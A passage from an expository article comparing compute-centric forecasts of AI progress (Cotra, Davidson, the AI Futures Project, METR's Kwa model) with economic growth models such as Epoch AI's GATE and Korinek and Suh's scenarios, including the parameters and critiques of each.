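| Long horizon | Brain-like speed, feedback after weeks to decades | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

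The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The anchors' medians span thirteen powers of ten, so the biological comparisons narrow the estimate only a little. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a small weight partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency.

For the second question, Cotra projected three trends. Algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. In the median case, affordable compute would then reach the requirement around 2050. Cotra assumed all three trends and did not let success with AI speed up any of them.

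### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required and her treatment of better algorithms as extra compute, but modelled the research and spending behind the trends instead of projecting them. He measures *takeoff* as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from using AI for the task and could reorganise their work around it within a year.

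The model runs in a cycle:

1. Developers spend some fraction of world GDP on compute for the largest training run.
2. The model multiplies that spending by hardware price-performance and by the quality of algorithms, which gives effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do. Counted in operations with 2020 algorithms, 10<sup>32</sup> is enough for 20% of tasks and 10<sup>36</sup> for all of them.
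4. AI takes over those tasks, both in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms, and people move to the tasks that remain.
5. GDP rises, chips and algorithms improve faster, and the next training run is larger.

The ratio of 10,000 in the third step strongly affects the result, and Davidson's evidence for it is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a ratio of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a ratio closer to 100. He settles on 10,000 and regards anything from 10 to 100,000,000 as plausible.

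Research has diminishing returns in the model. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles chips' price-performance about five times. For algorithms, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles efficiency only about 1.25 times, though he calls one of the estimates behind that figure shaky.

In a simplified version of the fourth step, suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can then put twice as much work into the other half, so output at least doubles. Running a vast number of AI copies on the automated half could raise output at most eightfold, because the human half becomes a bottleneck. If AI automates a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)<sup>3</sup>. Automating the first 20% of tasks therefore raises output by a factor of between 1.25 and about 2.

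The full model also includes machines and buildings, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without extra capital would raise GDP only about sixfold but make chip research about a hundred times faster. AI can therefore speed up its own development much more than it speeds up the economy.

With Davidson's preferred values, takeoff lasts about twelve years if AI does none of the work and about five if it does some. Across 10,000 simulations with varied parameters, the median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years in 80% of the runs that reached full automation by 2100. The median date for full automation was 2043, about ten years earlier than with Cotra's method.

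In the same runs, the median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years five years before full automation and 0.7 years one year before. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because the model has no delay between developing a system and putting it to use. His takeoff times describe what AI could do, and he expects most of its effect on the economy to come later.

For an economist, the more troubling omission is the profit motive. Companies in the model never compare the cost of a training run with what it might earn. Instead, the world "wakes up" once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, and investment then grows faster. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run starts to triple each year, and human effort on algorithms grows by 25% a year instead of 20%. Davidson admits that these assumptions are "hacky". A richer economy spends more on chips, but by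 a fixed rule. If developers earned too little from one model to pay for the next, they would still buy more chips every year. *GATE* later set out to fill this gap.

### Takeoff models after Davidson

Later forecasters kept effective compute but narrowed the subject from the whole economy to AI research. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 predicts when AI could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, and how quickly AI would improve after that. It bases the compute requirement on test results instead of the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. The project extrapolates this *time horizon*, guesses how long a horizon AI would need to do all the coding, and estimates the effective compute required to reach it.

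Compute still drives capability in this model, through larger training runs and through experiments to improve algorithms. In most of the simulations, though, better algorithms account for more than half of the progress. The model excludes automation in the wider economy and research on chips, so higher output cannot pay for more compute. Its step from skill at AI research to general ability is also very rough, by the project's own account.

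METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) strips the approach down further. Its author, Thomas Kwa, found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and built a smaller one. In Kwa's version the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve:

*f* = σ(*v* × (log *CS* − log *E*))

where *C* is compute and *S* the efficiency of algorithms, so that *CS* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly further gains turn into automation. The function σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. People work only on what AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human effort. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises *S* and therefore *f*. Kwa sets the path of *C* in advance, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and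 more slowly afterwards. In the median run AI does 99% of AI research by 2032.

Both models are less useful for macroeconomics than Davidson's. They derive capability from effective compute, but they don't include any effect of AI on the economy that changes how much compute developers can buy. An economist would have to add that link to the economy, and would also have to assume how far progress in AI research carries over to work such as nursing or accounting.

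According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A later update from the project in 2026 revised the modelling and made the dates slightly earlier again.

### More free parameters

Sceptics can object that this approach replaces one extrapolation with another that has more free parameters. Acemoglu's formula has four inputs. The AI Futures Model has 33, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of them come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One parameter governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and METR reports that this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When the project replaced its earlier model, its median date became roughly three to five years later, and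 it attributes more of the shift to changes in the modelling than to new evidence.

Compute-centric forecasters can reply that holding capability constant is also a parameter choice. In Kwa's equation, it means setting *v* to zero or assuming that neither compute nor algorithms will improve. An economist who thinks extra compute has steeply diminishing returns can choose a low *v* and defend it. Leaving the term out also assigns it a value, but without stating it, so nobody can check it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a fixed task list as the neutral starting point, but it doesn't justify Davidson's ratio of 10,000 or any other particular number.

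One wrong estimate had a large effect on the early models' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with later data. Both came close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote at the time that she had spent the least effort on this part of the forecast. With updated figures, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

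The error was to underestimate progress, so it doesn't support economists who assume none. Astral Codex Ten also credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve through more compute and steadily better algorithms, without a wholly new approach. But the comparison is mostly about inputs. It shows how fast effective compute grew, not how many more paid tasks AI can do with each tenfold increase, which Davidson had to guess.

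Kwa's model partly addresses the complaint about complexity, since it has eight parameters and gives broadly the same results as a model with 33. This agreement is only weak evidence that the results are right, because Kwa adapted the structure from the AI Futures Model and took the values from similar models and from asking around. The smaller model does make the disagreement easier to locate, because only two parameters change the date much. One is how quickly effective compute turns into automation, and the other is how quickly further improvements to algorithms become harder to find. Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but doubts this is possible, because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

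## GATE, a growth model with compute scaling built in

The developers in Davidson's model buy more chips every year whether or not their last AI model made money, and the later takeoff models leave out the wider economy. In March 2025, Epoch AI released *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which tried to fix both problems. It keeps Davidson's link from effective compute to automated tasks and adds it to a textbook growth model, in which a decision-maker weighs investment against consumption each year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it, thought it was better than earlier takeoff models at showing how automation earns money and how that money pays for more chip factories.

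The model has three parts. The first turns money into effective compute, the second turns compute into automated tasks, and the third turns tasks into output. Some of that output is then reinvested in compute.

### The price of effective compute

Hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of operations a year that one dollar's worth of chips performs. Software efficiency, *S*, is the number of operations with early-2025 algorithms that one operation is worth now, so it starts at 1. The price in dollars of one effective operation a year is

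1 / (*H* × *S*)

At the start, a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> effective operations a year.

Research improves both *H* and *S*, according to two equations of the same form:

growth rate of *H* = *θ* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *H*<sup>*φ*</sup>

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *S*<sup>*φ*</sup>

*R* is annual research spending, *λ* measures how much extra spending speeds up progress, and *φ* measures how much harder progress gets as researchers use up the easy ideas. *θ* is a constant chosen so that the starting growth rate matches recent data.

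| Default setting | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Starting efficiency | 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year per dollar | 1 |
| Starting research spending, *R* | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| *λ* | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| *φ* | 0.0769 | 0.32 |
| *θ* | 0.192 | 0.0307 |
| Starting growth rate | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Highest possible efficiency | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10,000 |

With these values, doubling research spending raises either growth rate by only about a tenth. Each doubling of software efficiency slows software progress by 20%, while each doubling of hardware efficiency slows hardware progress by 5%. Growth is also proportional to the number of powers of ten left before efficiency reaches its ceiling. By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the ceiling alone has halved their growth rate. The starting rate of 70% for software is cautious, since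 Astral Codex Ten's comparison put recent progress at about 200% a year.

Epoch AI has published two versions of the exponents. Its documentation gives the ratio *λ*/*φ* as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the exponents in the paper imply ratios of only 1.8 and 0.44. According to the documentation, progress can keep accelerating if the ratio stays above 1, but slows down even with rising investment if the ratio is below 1. The paper calculates *φ* using a *λ* of 0.4 for researchers' labour. It then cuts *λ* to 0.14, because extra money buys less than proportionately more research, but doesn't recalculate *φ*. The software ratio is therefore above 1 in the documentation and below 1 in the paper, and the documentation lists the returns to research among the settings that matter most.

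Chips themselves get more expensive when the world tries to buy many at once, since factories take about two years to build and need specialised equipment. If the chips added in a year amount to a fraction *x* of the existing stock, each dollar's worth at list price costs

[(1 + 2*x*)<sup>4</sup> − 1] / 8*x* dollars

where the 2 (a number of years) and the 4 (the steepness of the cost) are default settings. Adding half as much again to the stock costs 3.75 times the list price. Doubling the stock costs ten times the list price, and adding five times the existing stock costs 366 times. An enormous investment budget can therefore buy a much less enormous quantity of chips.

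### Training and running

Each year the model's decision-maker divides effective compute between training and running. Training is a single run that never ends, a simplification that matters little while compute grows so fast that the latest additions dwarf the rest. Because AI can solve harder problems by working on them for longer, running is a partial substitute for training:

*X* = *C*<sub>T</sub> × *ι*<sup>1/*m*</sup>

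*C*<sub>T</sub> is the effective compute used in training, *ι* (iota) is the largest useful increase in running compute, and *m* is the number of tenfold increases in running compute that can replace one tenfold increase in training compute. *X* is the amount of training compute that would give the same abilities without the extra running time. In *GATE*'s example, training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, *ι* is 100 and *m* is 2, so *X* is 10<sup>30</sup> × 100<sup>1/2</sup>, or 10<sup>31</sup>. Running the AI for 100 times as long therefore improves its abilities as much as making the training run ten times as large.

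The limit *ι* is 100,000 by default, which is equivalent to a 316-fold larger training run. Beyond this limit, extra running time has no effect, so harder tasks require more training.

The cost of running AI depends on the task. The model ranks all tasks by difficulty on a scale *i* from 0 to 1, and counts AI labour in *digital workers*, each of which does as much of a task as one person. With enough training, a digital worker needs 10<sup>15 + 9*i*</sup> effective operations a year. At the starting price, that takes about 50 cents' worth of chips for a task 30% of the way up the scale and $1 million's worth for the hardest task. The low end of the range comes from an early program for reading handwritten digits, and the high end comes from estimates of the brain, with a margin added because the brain is efficient.

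If AI can only just do a task when it runs for as long as is useful, the task costs 100,000 times as much. The 50-cent worker would then need $50,000 of chips, though that cost would fall as training continued. Training therefore increases the number of tasks AI can do and makes the most recently added ones cheaper.

In a review on Epoch AI's website, the economist Ben Golub asks for a clearer justification of this trade-off. Developers generally charge more per unit of text for their largest models. Golub suggests that a larger model may still be cheaper per task because it solves problems more directly, but he wants to see the argument written out with numbers.

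### From compute to tasks

The share of tasks that AI can do, *f*, stays at its starting value *f*<sub>0</sub> until *X* passes a threshold, *X*<sub>0</sub>. It then follows

*f* = *f*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>) × (log *X* − log *X*<sub>0</sub>) / (log *T* − log *X*<sub>0</sub>)

until *X* reaches *T*, the effective compute at which AI can do everything. By default *f*<sub>0</sub> is 10% and *T* is 10<sup>36.5</sup>. The threshold depends on a setting called the FLOP gap fraction. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is 10.8 powers of ten short of *T*. The default fraction of 55% means that automation takes place over the last 55% of that distance, so it begins at about 10<sup>30.6</sup>. From there, each tenfold rise in *X* adds about 15 percentage points. The ten-task economy gained one task per tenfold rise, and under this rule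 it would gain one and a half.

The evidence for this curve, the most important in the model, is thin. *T* comes from Cotra's biological anchors. For the FLOP gap, *GATE* cites Davidson and the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu's forecast also uses, as signs that AI could take over a good deal of work within a decade. It assumes that compute will grow by about five orders of magnitude in that time.

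In a 2025 podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin call the curve made up and wish that Epoch AI had spent less effort on chips and more on this step. They also object that the starting 10% has no basis. That objection is unfair, because Epoch AI chose the figure so that the model would start with the real share of world output spent on compute, and a study of automation in the United States from 1987 to 2017 found a similar figure.

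Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, which delayed the surge in growth by only a year, from 2027 to 2028. The delay was short because, under the model's formula, a smaller fraction makes automation start later but then go faster. A larger fraction does the opposite, so no value of this setting makes automation both start late and go slowly. Benzell tried the highest *T* that the online version accepts, 10<sup>41</sup>, and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thinks a model of this kind should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. According to Epoch AI's documentation, automation can be capped, for instance at 80% of tasks, but results up to a high cap are generally similar.

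### From tasks to output

World output, *Y*, is

*Y* = *A* × *E*<sup>1−*α*−*μ*</sup> × *K*<sup>*α*</sup> × *F*<sup>*μ*</sup>

where *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *F* is anything in fixed supply such as land, and *A* is total factor productivity, which never changes in the model. By default *α* is 0.35 and *μ* is 0, so land plays no role unless the user gives it one. *E* is effective labour, which combines the work done on every task:

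*E* = (∫ *E*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*ρ*</sup> d*i*)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of people working on task *i*, plus the number of digital workers if AI can do the task. The substitution parameter *ρ* is −0.65. A negative *ρ* makes tasks complements, and a lower value makes the bottlenecks tighter.

If AI provides unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks and the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, these settings imply that output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)<sup>1.65</sup>, with capital held constant. If nobody can change tasks, the factor is 1/(1 − *f*).

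| Tasks automated | Output if workers move freely | Output if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

Bottlenecks are severe at first, since even infinitely many digital workers on 30% of tasks cannot double output. They ease quickly as automation spreads, because human workers can concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain.

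The value of −0.65 has a weak basis. Epoch AI took it from a survey of studies that measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour in the US economy, but the parameter describes how easily one kind of work substitutes for another, which could be quite different.

Finally, a *social planner* makes every decision. This is an imaginary ruler whom economists use to work out the best possible path for an economy. The planner divides output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and splits compute between training and running. The aim is to maximise the total over time of

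e<sup>−(*β* − *n*)*t*</sup> × (*c*<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1) / (1 − *η*)

where *c* is consumption per person in year *t*, *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year), *n* is population growth (0.25%) and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (1.45). A computer searches for the best plan by adjusting the choices for every year, over a horizon of about 160 years, until no small change improves the total.

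### One dollar round the loop

Suppose the planner is already increasing the stock of chips by 50% this year and then moves one more dollar from consumption to chips.

1. At that pace of expansion, the extra dollar buys only 12.5 cents' worth of chips at list price. Shortages absorb the rest.
2. Those chips perform 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a year. About 30% of them fail each year, but better algorithms initially add 70% a year to what the others can do, so their effective compute grows.
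3. If the planner uses them to run AI on a fully trained task 30% of the way up the scale, they provide a quarter of a digital worker. An additional worker adds about $20,000 a year to world output at the start, so a quarter of one adds roughly $5,000.
4. That return soon collapses. Digital workers crowd into the few tasks they can do, while the other tasks hold output back. The planner then gains more by putting compute into training, which adds new tasks to the list.
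5. People move to the tasks that remain, output rises, and the planner invests part of the increase. Research has meanwhile raised *H* and *S*, so the next dollar buys more effective compute.

The absurd return of $5,000 on a dollar follows from the default settings and explains much of what the planner does. As soon as AI can do a task, labour for it costs almost nothing. The training needed to automate the next task is scarce, so the planner will pay almost any price for chips to get there sooner.

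### Growth rates

In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% while automation is under way. Even with modest returns to research, the economy in the model accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Epoch AI treated these results as describing how such an economy behaves and warned against reading the numbers as forecasts.

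In June 2025 Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, reported that growth in the model passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected rapid growth near full automation, but not this early, and concluded that economists overrate bottlenecks. GATE's default settings produce 23% growth in world output in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin each put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand.

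Growth can be this fast even when AI can do under a third of the work. In the formula above, the level of output depends on the share of tasks automated, so its growth depends on how quickly that share is rising. At 30% automation, growth of 20% a year requires AI to take over about 8.5 more percentage points of tasks each year, before counting any new buildings or machines. On the default curve, that takes a 3.6-fold annual rise in effective compute for training. The effective compute that Cotra and Davidson tried to forecast has grown much faster, by 10.7-fold a year. If effective compute for training only doubled each year, the same calculation would give growth of about 11%.

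The finding that 30% automation brings 20% growth therefore holds only for an economy that is moving quickly along the curve and has enough chips to use AI immediately for any work it can do. In the model, only the cost of chips delays the use of a new AI ability.

Epoch AI provides three optional changes that make the model less aggressive:

- **Research spillovers.** A firm captures only part of the benefit of its research, so the planner acts as though research were less productive than it is, by a factor of ten in the test that Potlogea and Ho report.
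- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner starts out giving even odds to two possibilities, that automation will stop at 30% of tasks or that it will eventually reach 100%.
- **Labour frictions.** Nobody whose task AI takes over can move to another one.

With all three switched on, growth at 40% automation is 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation. The uncertainty setting makes the planner cautious but doesn't allow for failure, because automation in the simulation always eventually reaches the highest level the planner thought possible.

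### The $25 trillion gap

The default planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. *GATE* estimates that the major AI firms spent around $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth as much. Stargate, the data centre plan announced by OpenAI and its partners, would total $500 billion, or 2% of the planner's spending.

Potlogea and Ho defend the logic. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that, so getting it sooner is worth an enormous amount. But they say they do not know why real investors behave so differently. Including research spillovers barely changes the initial figure, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to about 15% of world output, or more than $16 trillion. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow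 what everyone else does.

Spillovers make so little difference partly because the setting applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip. A company could not capture that full benefit, because competitors would also sell digital workers and drive the price down towards the cost of running them, leaving most of the gain to customers. Fradkin raises the same problem. Economists have long argued that society invests too little in technologies with many uses, because inventors keep only a small part of the technologies' value.

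Golub notes that a planner's choices match those of a market under ideal conditions, if research spillovers are ignored. The gap between modeled and actual investment could therefore mean that real investors face conditions far from that ideal or that their beliefs differ from the model's curve, and the gap alone can't show which. Potlogea and Ho count it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, with the caveat that AI might do harm. This evidence is weak because the $25 trillion depends on the same guesses about *T* and the FLOP gap that investors may be rejecting.

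This problem mostly affects forecasts for the early years. The model can reach 23% growth in 2027 only because its planner makes investments that nobody made in reality, so that part of the path has no value as a prediction. The slower path with the optional changes starts with investment of about 15% of world output, so it has the same problem to a lesser degree. The links from compute to tasks and from tasks to output may still be sound, since neither depends on who decides to invest.

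GATE was meant to improve on Davidson's treatment of investment, and its planner does weigh costs against benefits. But these are benefits to society, so the model still doesn't show whether a developer would earn enough from one AI system to pay for the next.

Before the release, Benzell had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate. A model with a single planner who saves for all humanity leaves out government deficits, differences between countries, and a large shift in who receives income. Workers now earn about two thirds of income, but under full automation it would all go to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. With investment as an input, users could also enter what companies actually spend and see how much growth remained.

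### Tasks that do not fit the formula

Golub's review is mostly favourable. He expects the model's treatment of technical progress to become a benchmark, especially its distinction between better algorithms and better hardware. He recommends publication, perhaps in a leading economics journal.

Golub's main worry is that *ρ* never changes. AI that handles routine work makes an experienced lawyer more productive, but a later system might also supervise that work and replace the lawyer. People and machines would then go from complements to substitutes within the period the model covers. Golub thinks many of the model's results could be fragile if *ρ* changed over time or varied across the economy.

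Benzell and Fradkin object that one value of *ρ* has to cover every pair of tasks, including trimming hedges and pouring lattes. They say most pairs are probably easy to substitute, but the few that are close complements will hold the economy back. They advise users to choose a much lower *ρ* than would fit the average pair. Potlogea and Ho reply that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years. But the planner's investment is least realistic in those years, so the test is less demanding than it sounds.

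The list of tasks is also fixed. AI that designs drugs would create more work for the people who run and take part in clinical trials, and Golub wants a fuller discussion of how such new tasks would affect the results. New tasks could keep *f* below 100% indefinitely, whereas the model assumes that enough compute eventually automates every task.

Some objections matter less. Benzell would divide training compute by five because competing companies duplicate work by training similar systems. On the default curve, this lowers automation by about 11 percentage points, and he accepts that it might delay events by only a year. Golub asks what would happen if today's exponential trends later levelled off. The model's ceilings on hardware and software efficiency already cause some levelling off, but they are so high that they have little effect in the first few years.

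### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI acknowledges most of GATE's larger omissions. The model has no role for data, although developers may run short of public text, and data on physical work is expensive to collect. It assumes that AI software can replace a person in any job, although laying bricks, for example, would also require a robot. Benzell and Fradkin think that full automation would mean replacing most of the world's existing equipment, which could be very slow. The model also leaves out regulation, rival firms and delays in adoption. It has no wages, prices or interest rates, so it can't be tested against market data that would reflect investors' expectations.

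Effective compute is a simplification. It treats an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability the same as one that creates a new ability. Some steps in training also have to happen one after another, however many chips are available. Epoch AI accepts that automation could therefore come earlier or later than the model predicts. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>31</sup> operations. Under the default settings, even if algorithms reached their 10,000-fold ceiling and longer running times gave their full 316-fold boost, automating the last task would take a training run of about 10<sup>30</sup> raw operations, which is within that range.

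The model makes automation look too easy because it leaves out data, robots, regulation and slow adoption, but two other omissions have the opposite effect. Because *A* is constant, AI in the model never invents a better material or a better way to run a factory. Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to turn on its heating, which would make it more efficient without automating any labour. The model would not include this gain. Epoch AI left out productivity growth partly because, with many parameter values, it would make output grow without limit in a finite time and make the planner's problem very hard to solve.

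The second omission matters more to some AI researchers, who expect AI to improve its own algorithms so quickly that its capability rises sharply before the economy or the stock of chips has grown much. GATE cannot produce this scenario. According to Potlogea and Ho, software efficiency in the model can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grows by more than 1,000% that year.

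Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticised from both sides. They recommend a middle position, in which AI may well speed up growth dramatically but nobody should be nearly certain either way, and they find confident sceptics harder to understand than confident believers. They also worry, fairly, that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would force the model to give the answer they want. But the errors on each side need not cancel out, because they affect different periods. A shortage of robots and slow adoption would delay growth over the next decade, whereas the inventions the model leaves out would matter most once AI can do a large part of the research. Correcting both could give a path that is slower at first and steeper later, rather than one in the middle.

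By late November 2026 the model had changed little. According to Epoch AI's documentation, it had the same three parts, still started in 2025 and took Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest training run. In an earlier version of the documentation, Epoch AI had warned that the search for the best plan can go wrong, and advised users to change a setting slightly and see whether the results jump. In March 2025 Epoch AI had promised a technical paper "in the near future" that would examine the predictions in more detail. Twenty months later, according to the documentation, the group still planned to release an analysis of which settings matter most.

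## The case for capability scenarios instead of a single extrapolation

Some economists take several paths for AI capability as given and work out what each would do to output, wages and government budgets. Acemoglu instead fixes the list of tasks AI can do, and *GATE* derives the list from a curve that its builders largely had to guess. Economists know something about what happens to wages when machines become plentiful, and scenarios let them apply it without first settling when that will be. This is useful because they have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve, and the people who study that question disagree by decades.

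Korinek and Suh's model is the most detailed example. The dates in their two AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In two more scenarios, machines never learn to do everything.

### Work in order of difficulty

Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller pieces than the tasks in exposure studies. Teaching economics is a single task in O\*NET, but they break it into pieces that include recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding students' questions and reading their faces. They assume that the set of pieces never changes, so a new job such as prompt engineering only combines old pieces in a new way. This partly answers Golub's complaint that a fixed task list leaves out new work, provided that future jobs don't require abilities nobody uses today.

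For a machine, adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. The automation index, *I*, which marks the hardest piece within a machine's reach, grows over time *t* as

*I* = *I*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>*gt*</sup>

Korinek and Suh choose a constant growth rate, *g*, to reflect trends such as Moore's law, under which chip performance doubles about every two years, and the growth of compute in leading AI systems, which doubles every six months. Nothing in the model's economy affects *g*. Households save part of their income and a richer economy builds more machines, but the extra machines can only do work that is already below the index. In one extension, compute is a separate kind of capital that is scarce and very profitable when a batch of tasks first becomes automatable, but buying more of it still doesn't raise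 the index.

The index follows the same rule in every scenario. As Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the scenarios differ in how complex human work is. For the two AGI scenarios, he and Suh take the year of full automation as an input and set the complexity of the hardest human task to the level the index will reach that year. If the index doubled every six months, full automation in five years would mean that this task needs about a thousand times as much computing as the hardest task machines can do now. For full automation in twenty years, the ratio would be about a trillion.

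### Growth and wages in four scenarios

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Eventually grows by 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Reaches the same growth rate sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
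| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, but never all | Surges, then grows more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 18% growth rate applies only after wages have collapsed, and it depends heavily on how much output each unit of capital produces. If that were 0.3 units a year instead of 0.5, the long-run formula would give 8% growth, with no change in what AI can do.

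Wages collapse when labour stops being scarce. Up to a point automation raises wages, because it makes the economy richer and workers move to the tasks that only they can do. But the remaining tasks eventually become too few to occupy everyone, and people start to compete with machines. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The simulations start with *K* at 4.6, *L* at 1 and 61% of tasks automated, so with no further investment the turning point would come at 82%. Saving increases *K* and postpones it. Beyond the turning point an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine does, and the wage equals the machine's output of 0.5. The starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, so workers end up earning about 64% less than at the start. Cunningham gives a fall of about 85% for the baseline AGI scenario, but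 that figure comes from a separate example in the paper, with a fixed stock of capital ten times as large as the supply of labour.

If tasks for people never run out, Korinek and Suh can calculate long-run wage growth exactly. Let *r* be the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks each year. With their parameter values:

- if *r* is at most 9%, wages grow at 2*r*;
- if *r* is between 9% and 18%, wages grow at 2 × (18% − *r*);
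- if *r* is above 18%, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the automation rate *r* is 1% a year, so wages grow 2%. Faster automation helps workers until the rate reaches 9% a year and hurts them beyond that, because the economy can't build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce. A forecaster who ran only one path could easily be wrong about whether faster automation would help or hurt workers on the others.

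Capability scenarios don't by themselves determine what happens to wages and output. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years and growth eventually stops, even under business as usual. In another simulation, where machines can also do research, output heads to infinity shortly after year ten. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter, but they don't combine them in one model.

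### Two simpler designs

*Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) makes its projections with almost no model. It starts from an official projection that US productivity will grow by 1.5% a year, or about a third in twenty years. In its "Level" projection, AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. These workers account for about 60% of the economy, so by Hulten's theorem output rises by an extra 18%, spread over ten years. Growth then returns to its old rate. "Level+Growth" adds another percentage point to annual growth throughout, because cognitive workers also invent things and put new ideas into practice. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, whereas in "Level" it rises by a little under 60%.

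The extra percentage point is a bigger assumption than it looks. In an illustration by Baily and colleagues, making the people behind innovation 20% more productive raises productivity growth from 2% to 2.4%. By the same logic, raising growth from 1.5% to 2.5% would require these people to become two thirds more productive. The two projections also count different effects of AI, and neither specifies what AI will be able to do. Baily and colleagues expect much more capable systems to follow, but they leave them out of their projection.

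Sytsma (2025) compares two extremes in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", it can replace them in both, and each AI agent does the work of between one and ten people. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain parameters at random. Average growth was 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World.

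A few explosive runs raise Agent World's mean growth rate to 5.8%. The median is 4.6%. In 2045 its economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but the gap is much smaller in a typical run. Growing at 4.6% instead of 2.0% for twenty years makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large. In 2% of the runs, Tool World grows faster.

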